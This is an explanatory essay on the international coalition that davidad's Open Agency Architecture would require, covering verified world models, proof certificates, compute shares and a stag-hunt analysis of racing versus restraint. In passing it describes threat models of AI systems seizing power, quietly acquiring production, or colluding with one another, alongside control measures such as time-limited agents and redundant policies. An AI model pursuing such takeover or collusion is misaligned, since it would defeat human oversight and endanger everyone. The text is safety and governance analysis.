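# The multilateral coalition assumed by the Open Agency Architecture

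## The Open Agency Architecture and why it needs a coalition

The Open Agency Architecture (OAA) is a plan for building a very powerful AI system out of separate parts that people can inspect, and for proving mathematically that the system stays within limits that many parties have negotiated. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who writes online as davidad, outlined it in December 2022 in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. No laboratory could carry out the plan alone, even if every technical part worked. Enough governments and AI companies would have to build the system together, refrain from racing each other to build something less safe, agree on what the system may do, and allow its use.

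### The question behind the plan

Dalrymple began by asking which strategy for building an AI system would help "ethically end the acute risk period" without creating catastrophic risks worse than the existing ones. *Acute Risk Period*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, defines the term as the stretch of history in which it is possible to destroy all of civilisation, whether by nuclear war or by building an AI that quickly becomes more powerful than the rest of humanity combined. Dalrymple is concerned with the danger from AI. Dalrymple's *AI Neorealism*, an earlier post from 2022, says the routes to an unrecoverable catastrophe include people using AI to destroy the world or permanently take it over, AI systems seizing power for themselves, AI systems gradually acquiring nearly all means of production through trades that look harmless, and AI-enabled militaries drifting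 into pre-emptive strikes. A company cannot end the acute risk period just by making its own AI safe, because somebody else can still build or misuse another one.

The idea of ending the acute risk period first and settling everything else later is older than the OAA. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2017), a nonprofit in Berkeley, described a sequence in which some technology ends the acute risk, a stable period follows, and humanity uses that period to work out what long-run future it wants. MIRI chose this order because it thought people would probably make irreversible choices badly under time pressure. Dalrymple likewise called his system a stop-gap, meant to hold off catastrophe while the harder philosophy continues.

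Dalrymple disagreed with MIRI about who needed to act. MIRI thought success was most likely to come from one well-run project, perhaps a start-up or a multinational collaboration, with enough of a lead to spend time on safety. Dalrymple wanted a strategy that would benefit a coalition of AI decision-makers (roughly a weighted majority of those whose choices matter). He thought any strategy that didn't do this would need unrealistic political victories.

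### The texts

The name and many of the leading ideas come from the engineer Eric Drexler. His *The Open Agency Model* contrasts a single opaque agent, which plans and acts on its own goals, with an "agency" in which some AI models draft plans, others criticise and compare them, and others carry out bounded tasks under human direction. Dalrymple's 2022 post presents a specific design that follows this pattern. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, April 2023) explains the design, based on conversations with Dalrymple, who proofread the text and wrote much of its annex, including the answers on governance. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) recast the plan as a research programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and a revision later that year added a section on international collaboration. After ARIA dropped the programme's dedicated machine-learning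 effort (ARIA, 2025), Nora Ammann, who followed Dalrymple as director, rewrote the thesis as *Safeguarded AI* (2026), keeping the mathematics but expecting less from international consensus. Dalrymple added a note to the 2022 post in March 2024 calling it largely outdated, so he may have since abandoned some of its details. He no longer uses "OAA" as a proper name, though he still considers Safeguarded AI, in its original design, an open agency architecture. These texts mention the coalition only in scattered phrases and paragraphs, and nobody has written down its full membership, rules or powers.

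### From world model to deployment

To illustrate the steps, suppose that a country wants an AI system to decide, minute by minute, which power stations run and how much they produce. In 2024, Dalrymple named this task, grid balancing, as a possible early demonstration.

Work begins with a world model, a formal description of how the relevant parts of the world behave. For the grid, this means generators, lines, storage, weather and consumer habits. AI systems draft the model from data and scientific papers, and people review the drafts much as programmers review each other's code. A version-control system records every edit, who has approved it, and where the reviewers agree to disagree. The model can include more than one forecast, so if two camps of engineers dispute how fast demand will grow, both views can stay in. Dalrymple relies on infra-Bayesianism, a branch of probability theory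 that represents uncertainty as a set of probability distributions, and he asks that a policy perform acceptably under the worst of them. This approach is convenient for parties who distrust each other's science, but the wider the set, the fewer policies will pass.

A specification then states, in the terms of the world model, what the system must achieve or avoid. Dalrymple's example from 2024 limits the harm that the AI adds. The probability that someone comes to harm with the AI controller running, who would have been fine had the AI done nothing, must stay below one in ten thousand. Slightly simplified, with v ranging over the people in the model:

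P( ∃v : Harmed(v, AI controller) ∧ ¬Harmed(v, do nothing) ) < 10⁻⁴

Much depends on how "Harmed" is defined. A blackout in a hospital surely counts, but a higher electricity bill may or may not. Language models that Dalrymple calls elicitors help people state their demands formally. Some of these models instead look for outcomes that satisfy every stated demand but that people would still hate, such as a grid that stays stable because the controller cuts off the same poor district every evening. Most of the demands are prohibitions, and a few describe the job the system is meant to do.

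Next comes the policy, the rule by which the AI system chooses actions. Developers train many candidates inside the world model by reinforcement learning, rewarding good results under different weightings of the specifications, while a simulator confronts each candidate with ways in which it could go wrong. A candidate also needs a proof certificate, which is evidence, checkable by a simple trusted program, that the policy meets its specification. For a family I of possible starting conditions, the certificate has to establish that

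for every C in I, P( unsafe course of events, given C ) ≤ p

where p is the agreed limit. The AI that searches for the proof can be very powerful and quite untrustworthy, because the checker will reject a bad proof whoever wrote it. This is where the plan differs most from ordinary safety testing. Testers put a finite list of questions to a model, and a clean result leaves open how the model would respond to a question that nobody asked. The certificate covers an infinite family of conditions, but only as the world model describes them. If the modellers forgot that transformers overheat, the proof will be sound and the transformer will still burn.

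A component called the bargaining solver picks one of the candidate policies as a compromise between the parties' wishes. The parties then receive reports on the proposed policy and on what would probably happen without it, and they use a collective rule, such as a weighted majority vote, to decide whether to go ahead. At this stage Kolly and Segerie also include red teaming, in which experts try to make the system misbehave, and interpretability work, which examines the network's internals. The interpretability work may be unnecessary if the proofs are good, but Dalrymple expected at least one party to insist on it.

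Deployment has an end date. The top-level policy plans in broad terms and hands narrow tasks to short-lived agents, whose rewards turn negative if they run past their deadline, so training pushes them to shut down gracefully. On the grid, a weekly plan might direct thousands of controllers, each managing one substation for a minute. If the plan goes badly, its owners can delete the top-level policy and go back to the world model. It is much less clear how long the top-level policy should run, and a government would view a licence for a week very differently from one for thirty years. Kolly and Segerie gave a week as their example. In Dalrymple's 2022 post, the "founding coalition" sets a limit of perhaps some decades, long enough to solve a more ambitious form of AI alignment and short enough to avoid locking in a bad arrangement.

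### Why one company or country is not enough

A country could do all of this for its own grid without anyone else's permission. But Dalrymple designed the OAA for a system whose actions would protect the whole world from dangerous AI, and he left the means open. Kolly and Segerie mention swarms of tiny robots and a very persuasive chatbot as options the parties might choose between. Acting on a global scale raises difficulties that a grid operator doesn't face.

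One reason the Open Agency Architecture needs a coalition is the delay it would impose on AI companies. Kolly and Segerie estimated that the major companies would have to stop developing ever larger models for at least a year, and longer if the world model took a lot of computing power to run. Money is probably the smaller problem. Kolly and Segerie expected the world model to be among the most ambitious scientific projects in history. Dalrymple agreed, but thought it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. A later reviewer in the comments on their post found that very implausible, and doubted that the method could deliver even a provably safe robot factory.

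The pause would also come when the plan's builders, and everyone else, were closest to building a dangerous system, because only AI systems close to general human ability could do the slowest part of the work, formalising so much science. Kolly and Segerie placed the required ability above the level at which they expected AI to begin improving itself, and concluded that the plan requires robust global coordination. Dalrymple later set out how much delay he thought the world could tolerate. The programme's most ambitious hope depended on showing that safeguarded systems could end the risk in under fifteen years and, in the meantime, yield more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI.

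While a verified system is being built, a rival could finish an unverified one first, and a proof about one AI system does not restrain another. Dalrymple's 2022 post includes this dependence on what rivals do in its Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis, which looks like a purely technical conjecture. The hypothesis is that verifying powerful policies could become practical soon enough for a switch to the plan to be a strong Pareto improvement (a change that makes every party better off) for an "implementation-adequate coalition". On that wording, the hypothesis would be false if a perfect proof method arrived a year after some company had released a catastrophic system.

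A company with a long enough lead could perhaps ignore its rivals, but it would still have to decide what its system should protect, and for whom. Much alignment research aims to give an AI an objective that captures what people really want, which researchers call outer alignment. Dalrymple sets this goal aside for the interim. His Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis is that a list of conditions people can understand would make a catastrophe unlikely without containing much of human ethics. He compares this to protecting people's hearing by keeping the volume below 80 decibels, which takes no deep understanding of music.

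The comparison is good but limited. Audiologists can measure what damages an ear, but nobody can measure which risks a population ought to accept, so somebody has to choose. Kolly and Segerie listed this "political bargain in place of outer alignment" among their main criticisms of the plan, and better mathematics helps with it less than with any other part. A method for making AI systems provably follow any specification will enforce a selfish one as reliably as a fair one. In 2024 Dalrymple acknowledged a substantial risk that the specifications would leave out people whom the system affects. Two years later, Ammann still listed making such choices legitimate for the people who live with them as an open problem.

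### The coalition's jobs, and the people it bargains for

The coalition has four jobs, described in different texts. First, it builds the system. In the 2023 annex, Dalrymple guessed that the useful techniques are spread across several AI companies, so he thought a joint programme like the International Space Station was more natural than a closed effort like the Manhattan Project. Second, it refrains from racing. In the 2024 thesis, this means using superhuman AI only inside systems that have quantitative safety guarantees. Third, it agrees on specifications, starting with what is open to negotiation. Fourth, it authorises deployment.

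Not every member has to do all four. A company might supply one component and have no vote on the finished system. A government without an AI industry has no AI development to hold back, but its consent could considerably affect whether other countries tolerate the result.

Members are also different from stakeholders. A member is a government or company that takes on some of the coalition's work and accepts its limits. A stakeholder is any party whose preferences enter the bargaining. In the grid example, the energy ministry, the network operator and the AI developer would be members. A patient on a ventilator at home would be a stakeholder, with more to lose from a power cut than any of the members but no role in building the system. Kolly and Segerie asked whether the stakeholders should be countries, religions, ethnicities, companies, generations or even people of the future. A solver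 can weigh the interests of future people, but they cannot carry out a member's duties, such as pausing a training run.

Dalrymple's wording leaves unclear whether coalition members or a wider group would authorise deployment. In 2022 he had the founding coalition set the time limit but gave the vote on deployment to "stakeholders", and in 2024 he again assigned the go/no-go decision to "diverse groups of stakeholders". Taken literally, this gives the last of the four jobs to people who may have done none of the others. He may have meant that, or he may have used "stakeholders" loosely for the members. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to join. If only members authorise deployment, everyone else depends on their goodwill, but if stakeholders do, a government could pay for the system, hold its own companies back for years, and then lose the vote on deploying it.

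## Which governments and companies would have to join

Dalrymple never listed the coalition's members. In 2022 he offered a test instead: the strategy has to be a strong Pareto improvement over the default for an "implementation-adequate coalition" of strategically relevant decision-makers. Each member's actual preferences settle whether it gains, supposing that it is well informed. If each decision-maker i has a strategic weight wᵢ, the plan passes when some coalition C meets two conditions:

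Σ wᵢ (members of C) > ½ Σ wᵢ (everyone relevant)

Eᵢ[uᵢ(plan)] > Eᵢ[uᵢ(default)] for every member i of C

Here uᵢ measures how much member i likes an outcome, for selfish reasons or otherwise, and Eᵢ is the average it would expect with good information. The first condition is only Dalrymple's rough gloss on "implementation-adequate", which literally means strong enough to carry out the plan. A majority may not be strong enough to do that.

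### The terms of the test

The default is what happens if everyone carries on as now, so a company compares a world where the coalition builds the system with one where all the companies race. This comparison excludes the more tempting case in which its rivals stop and it alone continues.

Judging by members' actual preferences means counting whatever they want, including a chief executive's desire to be rich and a government's desire to stay in power. But some preferences are about rank. If the United States mainly wants to stay ahead of China and China mainly wants to catch up, no plan can improve both countries' relative positions. Both can still gain, but only if they care more about avoiding a shared danger or gaining shared wealth than about their rivalry.

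Much depends on the clause about information. In the governance annex that Kolly and Segerie published, Dalrymple conceded that his case for joining relies on decision-makers believing that a race carries a real chance of existential catastrophe even for the winner. He thought that many of them already believed this and that the others could come to believe it. He suggested that early versions of the architecture might help by giving them a simple shared model of how to allocate research money and computing power. But experts who have read the same evidence still disagree widely about the size of the risk, so a well-informed minister could remain sceptical. And because the test is about what governments would want if they were informed, a plan could pass it even if every real government turned the plan down. Dalrymple partly guards against this by assuming only as much information as decision-makers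 could feasibly get.

He didn't explain why a majority should be enough, but presumably it's because the last holdout could demand almost anything if everyone had to agree. He also didn't define "strategically relevant". The term most naturally means anyone whose refusal could make the plan fail, whether by building a dangerous system first or by withholding something the builders need. A nuclear-armed state with no AI industry might also qualify, since it could threaten to attack the data centres.

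### Who could make up a majority

The weights could reflect computing power, talent, legal authority or military strength. Computing power, or compute, is the easiest to measure. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim, 2025) found that the United States hosted about 75% of the computing power in its sample of large AI machines, and China about 15%. The data run to March 2025 and cover perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world total, so the shares below are rough and may have changed since.

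| Coalition | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| United States alone | 75% |
| Everyone except China | 85% |
| United States and China | 90% |
| Everyone except the United States | 25% |
| Everyone except the United States and China | 10% |

On this measure, the United States has a majority by itself, so a coalition can reach one only if the United States joins, whether or not China does.

Other weights could change that, but not easily. Suppose compute accounts for a fraction a of the total weight, and the United States holds a third of everything else. The rest of the world then has 0.25a + 0.67(1 − a), which exceeds one half only if a is below 0.4. Even then, a majority without the United States would need China and practically every other country. If China also holds a third of everything else, the remaining countries have at most a third of the total for any value of a.

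So a majority without China is easy to assemble on paper. Whether it could carry out the plan depends on how long its members would have to hold back. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers had been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the United States stopped expanding and China continued at that rate, China would close a fivefold gap in

ln 5 / ln 2.5 ≈ 1.8 years

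This estimate is crude, because compute is only one ingredient of progress and the coalition's own safeguarded systems would improve in the meantime. Still, it suggests that the coalition would stay ahead through a one-year pause, the minimum that Kolly and Segerie expected, but would lose its lead if ending the acute risk period took the full fifteen years that Dalrymple allowed in the 2024 thesis. Even if chip shortages cut China's growth to about 1.6-fold a year, the square root of the rate assumed here, the gap would close in three and a half years.

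For anything like the longer version, China would have to join, or the coalition would need some way of restraining it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), members of MIRI's technical governance team, propose that Washington and Beijing lead a group of states in capping the size of training runs and limiting hazardous research, while people go on using today's safe applications. This differs greatly from the single well-run project that MIRI thought most promising in 2017. It would also require less of the two governments than Dalrymple's proposal, since they would only have to stop together, without building anything together. Verification is still a key part of the plan because the two governments don't trust each other.

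### What each kind of member would bring

National shares of compute don't show who decides how it is used. Companies owned roughly 80% of the compute in the 2025 sample, and the American total belongs largely to firms that compete with one another. Leading laboratories such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could contribute their best models and engineers. Their most valuable contribution would be to slow down, but they may not be free to agree to this because competition law can forbid such agreements between rivals.

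The US government would matter more than just one additional member. It could give companies legal cover to cooperate, impose the same limits on a company that refused, and control chip exports. If it opposed the coalition, a laboratory's promise to join would be worth much less. Adding up separate scores for compute and legal authority would not account for this influence, because one government decision can change how useful all the compute in its territory is to the plan.

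The Chinese government could play a similar role for its own companies. Several of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, so that anyone can download and modify them. These companies therefore matter more than their share of compute suggests. If one of them trained and published a dangerous model, it would become available to people far outside China, and nobody could recall the copies, even under a later agreement. Joining the coalition would mainly mean agreeing not to publish certain models. The companies might be reluctant to do this, since many of them win users abroad by releasing their models openly.

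Chip suppliers could matter more than most of the countries in the table, though they barely register in it. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. If they joined, the coalition could limit how fast outsiders expand their computing capacity. The limit would take a while to have much effect, because suppliers cannot take back the chips already running in outsiders' data centres.

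Suppliers give some middle powers bargaining power that their own data centres do not. Meyer, Kastrop and Klasen (2026), in *Neorealist Moment*, argue that multilateral frameworks are splintering into rival blocs and that middle powers should pool their capabilities in a "Third Pole" coalition. Such a bloc would not have enough compute to carry out Dalrymple's plan by itself. What it could ask for in return for joining depends on what share of the world's compute the plan needs. If 80% were enough, the United States could reach it with either the middle powers' 10% or China's 15%. If the plan needed 88%, the United States would need China, and the middle powers' compute would not be essential.

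Countries without much compute could still contribute scientists to review the world model, data about their own infrastructure, and places to test the system. Their acceptance also matters because, as Ammann observes in the 2026 thesis, a proof's usefulness depends on which parties are willing to act on it. For example, a Brazilian regulator would have little reason to rely on an American certificate for a system that nobody in Brazil had helped to examine.

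Some of the professional contacts already exist. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) names people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, South Korea's AI Safety Institute and the Emirati company G42. Institutions like these could plausibly supply reviewers for a shared world model. But the list does not commit any government to anything, including restraining its AI companies.

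### Splitting the work between laboratories

Dalrymple guessed that different laboratories are good at different parts of the architecture, which would give them a technical reason to work together. In the annex to Kolly and Segerie, he likened the resulting collaboration to the Apollo programme and the International Space Station. He thought plans that depend on tuning a single artefact would more naturally end up like the Manhattan Project.

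He didn't say which laboratory should do what. In 2023, Google DeepMind would have been a plausible choice for the policy search, since it had built MuZero, a program that masters games by learning a model of them and planning with it. Companies with strong language models could have worked on drafting the world model and eliciting people's demands.

The 2024 thesis weakens this argument. In it, Dalrymple describes a workflow in which developers make every AI component by adapting a copy of a frontier model to write models of the world, search for proofs or control a machine. A company with one good general model could in principle make all of these components itself, so the case for sharing the work rests more on politics than on differences in expertise.

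Safety is still a reason to use several suppliers. In a 2022 post, Dalrymple accepts Drexler's argument that designers can make collusion between AI systems very unlikely, but adds that this takes careful design and large ensembles. Kolly and Segerie mention deploying several policies that must agree before anything happens, much as airliners carry redundant flight computers. If one company trained all the models, they might share a hidden flaw. Models from competing companies, trained on different data, would probably fail in less similar ways, although this benefit would shrink if the companies copied each other's methods.

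The historical examples are less clear-cut than Dalrymple's contrast suggests. Apollo had thousands of contractors, but one government ran it, and it was part of a race with the Soviet Union. The Manhattan Project also spread its work across many companies and sites, and it had foreign partners. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Britain and the United States promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. Britain consented in July 1945. A year later Congress cut off most nuclear cooperation with Britain, and by 1948 the British had given up their veto. A country thinking of joining Dalrymple's coalition might find this precedent more worrying than anything in the history of space stations, because Britain helped build a decisive technology and then lost its say over how the United States used it.

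### How well the Space Station fits

The International Space Station is the best of the three comparisons for building the system. Fifteen governments signed its main agreement in 1998: the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and eleven European states. Each partner pays for its own contribution, and the partners try to settle shared costs by exchanging goods and services instead of money. Canada, for instance, supplied the robotic arm. Laboratories could contribute to the architecture similarly, with one providing a proof checker and another providing computing time.

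Partners' contributions to the International Space Station determine their shares of use. Outside the Russian segment, NASA has 76.6% of the station's shared resources, such as power and crew time. Japan has 12.8%, the European Space Agency 8.3% and Canada 2.3%. NASA's share happens to be close to the American share of AI compute. A partnership this unequal can evidently still attract smaller members, who get access to something they could not afford alone.

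Decision rights are unequal too. The partners aim for consensus, but if they cannot reach it in time, the American chair of the main coordinating board can usually decide. This is easier to accept because each partner keeps jurisdiction over the modules it registers and judges whether a proposed use of its own module is peaceful.

Members could build the architecture in pieces, but they would deploy a single top-level policy that acts on the whole world. They would therefore have to agree on how to use the finished system much more closely than the partners in the International Space Station ever did. Japan can run its own laboratory on the station under Japanese law, but it could not run its own portion of a policy that protects everyone from dangerous AI, because the policy's actions in one country would affect the others.

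The station's partners also stay together because they depend on each other's hardware. The Russian segment has long done much of the work of keeping the station in orbit, while the American side supplies much of the power, and cooperation continued after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. A member of an AI project, by contrast, could leave with a copy of nearly everything. Kolly recognised part of this problem in a comment on the 2023 explanation. He wrote that the formal models probably shouldn't be public, but that protecting them from theft or leaks makes it harder to coordinate internationally and invite many researchers. He thought openness might be acceptable if no other group could afford to train a policy inside the simulation.

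The station's partners share only the technical data needed to make the parts fit together safely, and can keep detailed designs to themselves. Members of an AI coalition could likewise withhold details of their chips or training methods from each other, but they could hardly withhold the world model, because the reviewers have to understand what they are approving.

China was never a partner in the International Space Station. In 2011 Congress barred NASA from working bilaterally with China without special approval, and since 2021 Chinese crews have lived aboard China's own station, Tiangong. China's absence did little harm to the original project, because a second station does not endanger the first. A second AI project outside the coalition's limits could endanger others, and the architecture is supposed to remove that danger. Russia is a more encouraging precedent. The United States brought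 its former rival into the station programme in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, partly to keep Russian rocket engineers from selling their skills elsewhere. Nothing comparable has weakened China's position or its reasons to compete.

### What it would cost, and who would pay

Dalrymple took the Large Hadron Collider as an upper limit for the cost of the world model. The collider cost around five billion Swiss francs to build. Kolly and Segerie describe the job as going through two million scientific papers, of which only a handful contain crucial information. The collider's budget would allow about 2,500 francs per paper. If the science were the only thing to model, that might pay for an AI system to draft the formal version and for an expert to spend a day or two checking it.

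The estimate looks weakest here. One commenter asked whether the world model would have to exclude every undiscovered software flaw that an AI could exploit, which might require formally verified computers throughout. The LessWrong reviewer who doubted the collider comparison thought this objection held up, and also doubted that the necessary sacrifices would be politically feasible even if all the technical parts worked.

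An error in the budget might not matter much. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each spent more than ten times the collider's construction cost on capital investment in 2025, so a coalition that included companies of this size could afford a world model several times more expensive than Dalrymple expected. ARIA's programme, by contrast, received about $74 million over four years, according to a later review under Kolly and Segerie's post. That is less than 2% of the collider's cost, which is enough for research on the tools but far too little to build a world model.

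Members could each pay for their own part of the construction, as the International Space Station's partners do. They could also follow CERN, the laboratory that runs the Large Hadron Collider, whose member states pay roughly in proportion to national income but have one vote each on its council. CERN's rule would appeal to smaller countries, but the United States seems unlikely to accept it for a system that could affect its own security.

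Neither rule deals with the larger cost, the income that AI companies would give up by holding back. This loss would fall mostly on the leading companies and the countries that tax them. A government with no AI industry would get the same protection from catastrophe while giving up almost nothing. Splitting the construction bill evenly would therefore leave the overall burden very uneven, and the leading companies might reasonably ask the others for compensation. Their governments could instead order them to hold back, but that might leave the companies worse off than under the default, in which case they could no longer count towards the coalition by Dalrymple's own test.

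## Why a member would join instead of racing

A government or company could prefer the coalition to a race and still refuse to join. It might expect the others to race anyway, or it might hope to win easily while they held back. Dalrymple's 2022 test leaves out both possibilities. In 2024, Dalrymple addressed them in an appendix to the programme thesis, treating the decision as a two-player game.

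### The choices and the assumptions

Each of two players chooses either a "safe design" or a "mainstream" one. A player that chooses the safe design commits to using superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees until the acute risk period is over. A mainstream player accepts no such limit. One player wins the race, and the winner's design determines what happens to both.

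Dalrymple scores the results from 0 to 1. An accident, meaning a catastrophe that ruins the future for winner and loser alike, scores 0. Winning with mainstream AI that turns out to be aligned scores 1. His other assumptions are these:

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance of an accident with a safe design | 0.6% |
| Chance of an accident with a mainstream design | 50% |
| Chance that a safe player beats a mainstream one | 5% |
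| Chance of winning if both choose the same design | 50% |
| Loser's value if mainstream AI wins, relative to the winner's | 10% |
| Loser's value if a safe design wins, relative to the winner's | 99% |

Dalrymple uses the 50% accident risk to express ignorance, not to make a forecast. He chose the midpoint between 0 and 100% because it can't be very far from any other possible figure, and called it "minimally confident".

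The remaining ingredient is the cost of restraint. For T years, safe systems earn only a fraction α₀ of what unconstrained AI would earn. After that the danger has passed, and the players can use AI freely. Earnings in the distant future count for less than earnings now, so Dalrymple multiplies each year's value by a discount factor γ for every year of waiting. The fraction of the total that a safe player keeps is

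α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ

The first term covers the reduced earnings during the restricted period, and the second covers the full earnings afterwards. Dalrymple set the discount rate at 5.33%, the US federal funds rate when he was writing, so γ is 1/1.0533. For the situation after a successful research programme, he assumed ten restricted years and an α₀ of 16.9%:

α = 0.169 × (1 − 0.595) + 0.595 ≈ 0.66

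A player could give up five-sixths of its AI earnings for a decade and lose only a third of their total value, because about 60% of that value comes later.

### The four payoffs

Suppose that both players choose the safe design. Each has an even chance of winning, the loser does almost as well as the winner, and an accident is very unlikely. Each can expect

0.994 × (0.5 × 0.663 + 0.5 × 0.657) ≈ 0.66

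A safe player facing a mainstream one nearly always loses. It then gets a tenth of the winner's value, provided that the winner's AI doesn't cause an accident:

0.05 × 0.994 × 0.663 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.10 ≈ 0.08

The mainstream player in that contest nearly always wins, but half of its victories end in an accident:

0.95 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.657 ≈ 0.51

If both go mainstream, each has an even chance of winning and the accident risk applies whoever wins:

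0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.10) ≈ 0.28

All four results match the ones that Dalrymple published.

| A player's own choice | The other chooses safe | The other chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Safe (join) | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream (race) | 0.51 | 0.28 |

### Stag hunt, prisoner's dilemma or deadlock

If the other player joins, joining is the better choice, worth 0.66 against 0.51 for racing. If the other player races, racing is better, worth 0.28 against 0.08 for joining. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither player can gain by changing its choice alone.

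Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, but either can leave to catch a hare alone. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, assigns each hunter 3 if both hunt the stag and 1 if both hunt hares. If only one hunts hares, that hunter gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Dalrymple's payoffs rank the outcomes in the same order.

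The better-known prisoner's dilemma differs from a stag hunt only in that racing alone beats mutual restraint. Each player therefore races whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, illustrates the difference with nuclear weapons. Building them can be a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that gets them first can take something from its rival. Once both countries have them, deciding whether to use them looks more like a stag hunt, since neither gains by attacking a rival that can retaliate. In a deadlock, the players prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, so they have no reason to agree to restraint.

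The game the players are in depends heavily on how long restraint would last and how much safe systems would earn in the meantime. Dalrymple estimated that the perception in 2024 was 30 years of research and 3% of unconstrained AI's value. With those numbers, mutual restraint is worth 0.23, less than the 0.28 from racing, so the players are in a deadlock. With 20 years and 5%, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma, with 0.38 for mutual restraint and 0.49 for racing alone. Dalrymple hoped that a successful programme would change the perception to 13 years and 6%, which would make the game a stag hunt. He thought the reality would be better still, at ten years and 16.9%, the figures he used in the appendix.

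The programme therefore aimed partly to change what decision-makers believe. Dalrymple wanted a global scientific consensus that safeguarded systems were feasible, could eventually defend humanity against rogue AIs, and would meet his conditions of under 15 years and over 5% of unconstrained AI's value. He argued that this consensus would be enough to create a new cooperative equilibrium, although Ammann later thought it less likely to emerge.

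Dalrymple didn't publish the exact boundaries between the games, so the boundaries below, and any later figures that vary his assumptions, are new calculations using his formulas. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium if α is above about 0.505. The restricted period can last about 14 years if safe systems earn 5% of normal returns, and about 17 years if they earn 17%. A 15-year period would need safe systems to earn nearly 9% of normal returns. A programme that only just met both of the thesis's conditions would therefore leave the players in a prisoner's dilemma. The shortfall is small, and Dalrymple was presumably using round numbers.

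The formula implies that short restrictions are surprisingly easy to sustain. If the restriction lasted 13 years, mutual restraint would be an equilibrium even if safe systems earned nothing during that time. That might make sense for a patient government with other sources of revenue. But a company that has promised its investors rapid growth would probably go bankrupt first, a possibility the model leaves out.

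In *AI Neorealism*, Dalrymple was already optimistic that decision-makers could negotiate a suitable strategy once one became clear, even if it wasn't strictly competitive with ordinary AI development. The appendix quantifies this view. A safe approach can be much less profitable than the alternative, as long as the players believe the sacrifice will end reasonably soon.

### How sure a member has to be

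A successful programme would add a cooperative equilibrium without removing the race. Members would then face what game theorists call the assurance problem: each would gladly join if it were sure enough that the others would. Let p be the probability that the other player joins. Joining is the better choice if

p × 0.656 + (1 − p) × 0.080 > p × 0.508 + (1 − p) × 0.275

which means that

p > 0.195 / (0.148 + 0.195) ≈ 0.57

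A player needs to be about 57% confident that the other will join before it would join too. If it thought the other was equally likely to join or race, it would race, even though both players would be much better off if both joined.

The 57% figure relies on Dalrymple's hoped-for reality of ten years and 16.9%. But players act on what they believe, and he expected them to believe in 13 years and 6% even if the programme succeeded. With those figures, mutual restraint is worth 0.53 and racing alone 0.50, so a player gains only 0.03 by joining a willing partner. Joining while the other races still lowers its payoff by 0.20, so it would need to be about 87% confident that the other will join. Convincing decision-makers that restraint is slightly better than racing alone would therefore achieve little, because even a small suspicion that the other side will race would outweigh the advantage.

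More players can make cooperation harder. Suppose that one racer is enough to ruin the arrangement, that the players decide independently, and that the payoffs stay the same. A member then needs to be 57% confident that all the others will join. With two others, each must be about 75% likely to join. With four, each must be 87% likely, and with nine, 94%. A coalition with a dozen essential members could therefore fail even if each was very likely to cooperate.

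Some of these assumptions are too pessimistic. If a coalition of five could cope with one holdout, each of the other four would need to be only 65% likely to join. Players don't always decide independently, either. A government that orders all its AI companies to hold back replaces several uncertain choices with one. A crowded race is also less attractive to enter, since each of five equal racers can expect a payoff of 0.14 instead of 0.28. The 94% figure illustrates why Dalrymple's coalition would benefit from having few members whose refusal could wreck it, though it isn't a forecast for a ten-member coalition.

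Members could try to reassure each other by announcing that they will join, but in this game such announcements are less informative than they seem. A player that secretly intends to race gets 0.51 if the other joins and 0.28 if the other races, so it also wants the other to believe it will join. The economist Robert Aumann made this point about stag hunts in 1990.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably (Karpf, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). Altman wrote that companies should start coordinating without waiting for legislation, and that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be" (quoted in ABC7, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026).

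The statements are encouraging, since a company that thinks all its rivals oppose restraint has no reason to consider it. But an executive who planned to continue at full speed could have made the same statements. Evidence that a company had slowed down would be far more persuasive than these statements, provided its rivals could check it.

Karpf doubts that the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. He thinks regulation can change what the market rewards. In Dalrymple's game, a law could make racing less profitable, which would help even if no company trusted another's promises. Such a law would work best between companies in one country, because no government can fine a rival government's laboratories.

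### How dangerous the race has to look

Dalrymple uses an accident risk of 50% for mainstream AI. With everything else unchanged, mutual restraint is an equilibrium only if that risk is above about 34%. Below that, racing alone is worth more to a player than mutual restraint, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Above about 93%, racing is so dangerous that a player would hold back whatever the other did, a case Dalrymple calls "No Conflict".

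The assumed safety of the safe design matters much less, because mutual restraint would remain an equilibrium until the design's accident risk reached about 24%. He assumes 0.6% without giving a derivation, and critics of the world model have good reason to think that figure optimistic. But the coalition can survive some flawed proofs, as long as the alternative is far more dangerous.

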